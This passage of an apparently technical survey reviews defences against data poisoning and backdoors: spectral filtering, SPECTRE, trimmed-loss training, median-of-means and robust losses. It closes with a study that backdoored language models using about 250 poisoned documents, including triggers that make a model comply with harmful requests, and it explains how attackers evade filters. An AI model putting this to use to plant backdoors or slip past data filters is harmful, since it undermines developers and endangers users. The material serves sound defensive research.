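2. For each class, record the features that a late layer computes for every training image with that label, and subtract their average.
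3. Find the direction in which these centred features vary most, and score each image by its squared distance along it.
4. Delete the highest-scoring images in every class, one and a half times as many as the attacker could have added.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The attacker copies images from one class, changes a pixel or adds a small mark to each copy, and labels the copies as another class. A network trained on the data with these copies added classifies ordinary photographs normally but assigns marked ones to the class the attacker chose.

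The same filter fails on raw pixels because clean photographs differ from one another far more than a small mark changes any one of them. Training increases the mark's effect on the network's features, because the mark reliably predicts the false label and the network strengthens any feature that responds to it.

With 250 poisoned images, or 5% of a class, the attacks in the main results succeeded on 74% to 99.8% of marked test images. After filtering and retraining, the network misclassified marked images about as often as a network trained without poisoned images, and its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% to 93%. In the worst case, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but these were too few to recreate the backdoor, and the attack succeeded only 2% of the time.

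Tran and colleagues also tried methods from robust optimisation, a category in which they include Sever and robust gradient descent. They report that these methods could not reliably detect the poisoned images, but they give no numbers.

Their theory uses the same two-group calculation as the variance certificate. If the features of each group have variance at most σ² in every direction and the two means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, the direction of largest variance separates nearly all poisoned examples from clean ones. At a corruption rate of ε = 5% within the class, this gap is about 11σ. In mean estimation, a group of outliers closer than this does little harm because it hardly shifts the mean, but a backdoor can work whether or not the poisoned examples shift the mean of the features.

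### Why the covariance has to be robust too

Feature filtering can miss poisoned examples that are far from the clean data if the clean data vary even more in some other direction. Suppose the clean features have variance 100 along direction A and 1 along direction B, and an attacker adds 125 examples to a class of 5,000, all 10 units away along B. These examples raise the variance along B to only about 3.4, so the filter uses direction A, where the poisoned examples are ordinary. It then deletes clean examples, and the poisoned ones become a larger share of the class.

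*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by whitening the features, which means rescaling them so that the clean data have variance 1 in every direction. In the example, whitening brings the variance along A to 1 but leaves the variance along B at 3.4, so B stands out. The rescaling has to use the covariance of the clean data alone, because using the covariance of all the data would rescale B to variance 1 as well and hide the attack.

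SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean mean and covariance with the robust estimator that Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane and colleagues published in 2017. It then scores each example by a weighted average of its squared distances in all directions, with more weight on directions where the whitened data still vary too much. This is a compromise between scoring by total length, which works poorly when the outliers stand out in only a few directions, and scoring along a single direction, which works poorly when they are spread over several.

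The attacks in the table added images of trucks to the "deer" class of CIFAR-10. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned image has one of three marks, so the outliers don't all lie in the same direction. The attacker then uses all three marks together at test time. The periodic attack adds a faint wave pattern instead of a pixel. The last three columns give the share of marked test images that the network classifies as deer.

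| Attack | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 83% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 97% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 250 | 91% | 37% | 0.0% |
| Periodic | 500 | 98% | 98% | 0.4% |

When 125 images carried a one-pixel mark, the original filter made the attack more successful. It also failed with 250 marked images, although Tran and colleagues had used it to remove most backdoors that relied on that many. The two papers used different pairs of classes and different marks, so the filter's success seems to depend heavily on such details.

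Robust estimation accounts for much of SPECTRE's improvement. Of 250 images with a periodic mark, a version without whitening removed 2, a version that whitened with the ordinary covariance removed 105, and the full method removed 248.

The theorem behind the covariance estimator does not cover these experiments, because it assumes Gaussian data and about d²/ε² examples. With d = 4,096 features and a corruption rate ε of 5%, that is nearly 7 billion examples, ignoring constants, but each class has only 5,000. SPECTRE first reduces the features to a smaller number k, but even k = 20 would require 160,000 examples. Results also depend heavily on k. With k fixed at 20, the method removed 76.5% of poisoned examples on average but none in its worst case. Hayase and colleagues choose k automatically, by looking for the value at which the outliers stand out most clearly from the remaining data.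 This raised the average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%. The learner still has to supply an estimate of the number of poisoned examples.

Other attacks have defeated both filters. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images whose features differ little from those of the class they join. Even when the class to inspect was known, spectral signatures flagged about 135 images that, in most tests, included none of the 100 poisoned ones. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) studies attacks on methods that compress a large data set into a small synthetic one. SPECTRE separated the poisoned examples in photographs of house numbers, but not in CIFAR-10. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack tested on models of program code succeeded 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

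### Dropping the examples a network fits last

The learner can also remove suspicious examples during training, before the network has memorised them. Shen and Sanghavi (2018) do this in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*. They train for a short time, keep a fixed share of the examples with the lowest loss, restart training on those, and repeat. This applies hard thresholding, the idea behind TORRENT, to any model that has a loss.

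Like early stopping, the method works only if the network fits the pattern shared by the clean examples before it memorises the false labels. This is less likely when the false labels agree with one another. Suppose 40% of the labels in each of ten classes are wrong. If the errors are random, 60% of the examples in a class still have the correct label, and each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 4.4%. If all the errors in a class have the same wrong label, that label appears on 40% of the examples, and the false pattern is nearly as easy to learn as the true one.

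Shen and Sanghavi tested both kinds of error on CIFAR-10 with a 16-layer network. They ran four rounds with early stopping, then four rounds of full training. In each round, they kept a share of the data five percentage points below the true share of clean examples.

| Label errors | Clean labels | Ordinary training | Trimmed training | Training on clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
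| Random | 50% | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| Random | 30% | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |
| Same wrong label | 90% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Same wrong label | 60% | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |

The last three columns give accuracy on test images. Trimming recovered most of the lost accuracy except when 70% of the labels were wrong. It also needs a reasonable estimate of the share of clean data. On a small set of handwritten digits with 30% clean labels, accuracy was 84.5% when the method kept a share of the data 5 percentage points below the true clean share, and 68.0% when it kept 15 points below.

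The approach does not require labels. Shen and Sanghavi trained a network to generate images like those in a mixture of 70% handwritten digits and 30% pictures of clothing. After five rounds of trimming, 97% of the images kept were digits.

They also repeated Tran and colleagues' backdoor attack on four pairs of classes. Trimming cut the attack's success rate from 96% or more to between 0.1% and 1.3%, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary images. Early stopping was essential, and they describe performance without it as poor. Feature filtering, by contrast, requires the network to have learned the backdoor, because the backdoor can't be detected in its features until then.

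An attacker might evade trimming by making the poisoned examples easier to learn than the clean ones. Suppose a linear model is trained on 50,000 clean examples and 250 poisoned ones. Each clean example has an input x equal to 1 or −1 and the label y = x. Each poisoned example has x = 1, the false label −1, and a second input of size s that is zero in the clean data. For small s, gradient descent fits the clean examples first. Once s exceeds about 20, it fits the poisoned examples faster from the start, so a learner who keeps the examples with the lowest loss keeps every poisoned one.

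Shen and Sanghavi leave open when networks fit clean examples first. Their theorems cover generalised linear models, in which a fixed set of features determines the output, and assume that only the outputs can be wrong. For linear regression, if enough of the examples are clean and every large subset of the features is well conditioned, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, up to an error from label noise that more data does not remove. The theorems would apply to the last layer of a network if the other layers stayed fixed, but not to training the whole network.

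The learner could rank examples by the size of their gradients instead of their losses. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the network's output is larger exactly when the loss is larger, so both give the same ranking. The gradient with respect to the weights also depends on the size of the inputs to each layer. Ranking by this gradient can expose an outlier with a low loss, like the one at x = 100 in the regression example, but it can also make the learner drop clean examples with unusual inputs.

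### Taking medians of the loss

A third approach keeps all the data and changes what training minimises. *DeepMoM* (Huang and Lederer, 2021) adapts the median of means, which splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. The median of means is reliable as long as more than half the blocks contain no outliers (*Robust classification via MOM minimization*, 2018).

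DeepMoM trains two copies of the network against each other. At each step, it computes how much worse the first copy does than the second on each block of data, and finds the block where this difference is the median. It uses that block to improve the first copy, then improves the second copy in the same way. When training ends, it returns the first copy. With a single block, this reduces to ordinary training.

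Blocks must be very small when the corruption rate is high. If 25% of the examples are outliers in random positions, a block of two is clean with probability 56%, but a block of three is clean with probability 42%. At a corruption rate of 5%, blocks can hold 13 examples. Each update uses only one block, so most of the information in the batch goes unused and the updates are noisy.

Huang and Lederer also tested DeepMoM on medical data to which they had added no errors. The task was to identify which of seven types of cancer a sample came from, using measurements of 1,881 small RNA molecules in each of 2,597 samples. DeepMoM was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the same network with ordinary training and 84.4% for the better of two versions of logistic regression. DeepMoM's accuracy may be overstated, because they chose the number of blocks by cross-validation on the whole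 data set. The ordinary network was also a weak baseline, since logistic regression beat it.

In simulated regression with a five-layer network, the noise in 25% of the outputs was replaced with very large values. As a multiple of DeepMoM's error on clean data, the resulting error was 2.5 for DeepMoM, 69 for Huber's loss and 122 for squared loss. When the inputs were corrupted instead, the errors were much closer, at 1.4 for DeepMoM, 1.9 for Huber's loss and 1.8 for squared loss.

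These comparisons are flawed because Huang and Lederer report DeepMoM's results for the number of blocks that gave the lowest test error, which a real user could not know. On clean data, DeepMoM's error was 1.0 and that of squared loss was 1.6, even though DeepMoM with one block has the same objective as squared loss. Some of DeepMoM's advantage therefore probably comes from choosing the number of blocks this way and not from robustness. The corruption was also random. The paper's only theorem guarantees that training converges if some setting of the weights brings the objective to zero, but it does not bound the harm that outliers can do.

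### Losses that ignore large errors

*Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) replaces squared loss with one based on a β-divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that gives less weight to improbable observations. If the label noise is Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ, minimising this loss means maximising the average of

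exp(−βr²/(2σ²)),

where r is the residual and β is between 0 and 1. In the gradient, each residual gets this exponential as its weight. With β = 0.5, an example with a residual of σ has a weight of 0.78, and one with a residual of 5σ has a weight of 0.002. Under Huber's loss, by contrast, an example with a huge residual keeps pulling with a constant force.

The paper proves that the method has a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible. At least half the data must be corrupted to drive the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. The result is asymptotic (it assumes unlimited data) and holds "at the assumed model", where the network and noise distribution describe the clean data correctly. A breakdown point doesn't measure how accurate the estimate is at lower corruption rates. The paper also analyzes influence functions, which measure how the estimate responds to a vanishingly small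 amount of corruption.

These are properties of the loss's minimiser, which training may not find. In the example of 99 clean points and an outlier at x = 100, with β = 0.5 and σ = 1, the best slope is 1, where the average of the exponential is 0.99. A slope of about −0.99 is also a local optimum, with an average of 0.38. Gradient descent from zero reaches the correct slope because the outlier's residual is so large that its weight is almost zero. But if gradient descent starts from the least-squares slope of −0.98, where the outlier fits slightly better than the clean points, it moves to the wrong optimum and stays there. A network's loss can have many more local optima.

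*rSDNet* (2026) applies a similar idea to classification, using a two-parameter family of divergences that includes the β-divergences. It proves that on clean data the loss leads to the best possible classifier, and it examines robustness to infinitesimal contamination and to uniform label noise. The infinitesimal analysis takes the limit as the corruption rate goes to zero, so it does not directly give a bound at a rate of 1%.

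Uniform label noise replaces a label with any of the other classes, with equal probability, and it is a mild form of corruption. Suppose the loss is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the label. With K classes, the losses for all possible labels then add up to K − 1, whatever the network predicts. If a fraction η of the labels are wrong, the expected loss is

η + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × (the loss on the true label).

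With ten classes, the factor multiplying the true loss stays positive until 90% of the labels are wrong, so noise below that level does not change which classifier is best. An adversary would instead concentrate the errors on one group of similar inputs, which also defeats early stopping.

Robust losses offer little protection against a backdoor because the poisoned examples have small residuals once the network fits them, and so receive full weight. Sever's scores fail on memorised examples for the same reason.

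### Combining gradients from many workers

Robust gradient estimates are more practical in distributed training, where each computer, or worker, sends a server the average gradient on its own data. In federated learning, for example, the workers may be phones or hospitals that keep their data private. The server can limit the damage from bad workers by combining the gradients with a median or a filter instead of a plain average.

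The server compares only one vector per worker, and these vectors vary less than single-example gradients. If every worker averages 10,000 examples from the same distribution, the spread of the clean vectors is 100 times smaller, and the error of a robust mean shrinks by the same factor.

This advantage disappears if the attacker can plant a few poisoned examples in every worker's data. Every worker then computes a slightly corrupted gradient, the gradients still resemble one another, and the server has no clean majority to rely on.

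A median can also do worse than the plain average when the workers' data differ and the attacker can change only labels. Suppose 100 workers train a logistic regression with one input x, which is always 1 or −1. At w = 0, an example's gradient is −yx/2. For 60 of the workers, y = x in half the examples and y = −x in the rest, so each sends a gradient of 0. For the other 40, y = −x in every example, so each sends 0.5. The correct average is 0.2, but the median is 0, so it is off by 0.2 even without an attack. If an attacker flips every label held by five workers, each of their gradients changes by at most 1, and the plain average moves by at most 0.05.

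Flipping labels cannot do more damage than this because an example's gradient is never longer than its input. If the five workers can send whatever they like, each can send 1,000 more than it should, which moves the average by 50 but leaves the median at 0. The choice between the average and the median therefore depends on whether the attacker controls the workers' computers or only their labels.

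Robust aggregation also leaves networks vulnerable to backdoors, since a small error in the gradient can still allow one. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* adds a second, "shadow" model. The main model trains continually on data from all the workers, while the shadow model starts afresh in each iteration and trains only on data from workers that a filter classifies as honest. The shadow model also stops training early, before it can learn a backdoor from any malicious workers the filter has missed. The paper proves that this prevents backdoors in a simplified setting with SPECTRE as the filter.

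### Poisoned documents in language models

Large language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of that text an attacker has to control. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of it, which for a large model means an implausible number of documents.

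They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training data per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also tried half and twice as much for some of the smaller models. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated each combination three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

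The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 means noticeably degraded text, and the successful attacks ended above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035%, about 20 times as much, for the smallest, with no clear difference in the result.

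In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, this time with a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended largely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack required more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, so packing many poisoned examples into one step wastes some of them.

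The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The poisoned examples trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its scores on standard tests hardly changed. The results were similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

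The study does not show that 250 documents are enough to compromise a finished commercial model. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the behaviours were simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

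They did not test data filtering or robust losses. They cite earlier work showing that backdoor attacks are feasible with preference data, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. None of that work examined how the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack changes with the amount of clean data.

### What a fixed count means for guarantees in fractions

The theorems in earlier sections bound the error by a function of the corruption rate ε, often of order σ√ε. If an attacker has a fixed number of documents, ε falls as the data set grows, so the bound improves. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, √ε fell from 0.006 for the smallest model to 0.0013 for the largest, but the attack was equally effective on both. The bound remains correct, but it limits the average error on clean text, which a backdoor hardly affects.

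Detection can even become harder as the amount of clean data grows. The result of Tran and colleagues requires the two groups of features to be σ√(6/ε) apart, which is about 410σ for the smallest model and 1,900σ for the largest if ε is measured in tokens. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a learner could inspect smaller groups of similar documents, where the poisoned ones would be a larger share. But the same 250 documents stand out less in a larger data set if the filter uses only excess variance across the whole set.

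Removing most of the poisoned documents does not help much against an attacker who can add more. A filter that catches 60% of them leaves 100 out of 250, which was too few for the attack to work in these experiments, but the attacker can plant 625 to leave 250. Even against a filter that catches 99%, the attacker needs only 25,000 documents, or about 0.016% of the largest model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to control 0.27% of a typical training set.

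The median of means does give a guarantee in terms of the number of corrupted examples. If the learner splits the data into 501 blocks, 250 poisoned documents can spoil at most 250 of them, however large the data set is. In the linear spam filter described earlier, no clean email contains the trigger phrase, so the gradient for the phrase's weight is zero in every clean block. Because most blocks are clean, the median of the block gradients for that weight is also zero, and the backdoor never forms.

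But the same rule stops the spam filter from learning about any word that appears in fewer than half the blocks, including rare words that are useful signs of spam. Methods that don't use medians can have the same problem. If replacing any 250 documents never noticeably changes what a model learns, the model cannot learn a fact that appears in only 250 documents. Language models are useful partly because they learn such facts, so a defence needs a way to tell rare facts from planted ones, such as knowing which sources to trust.
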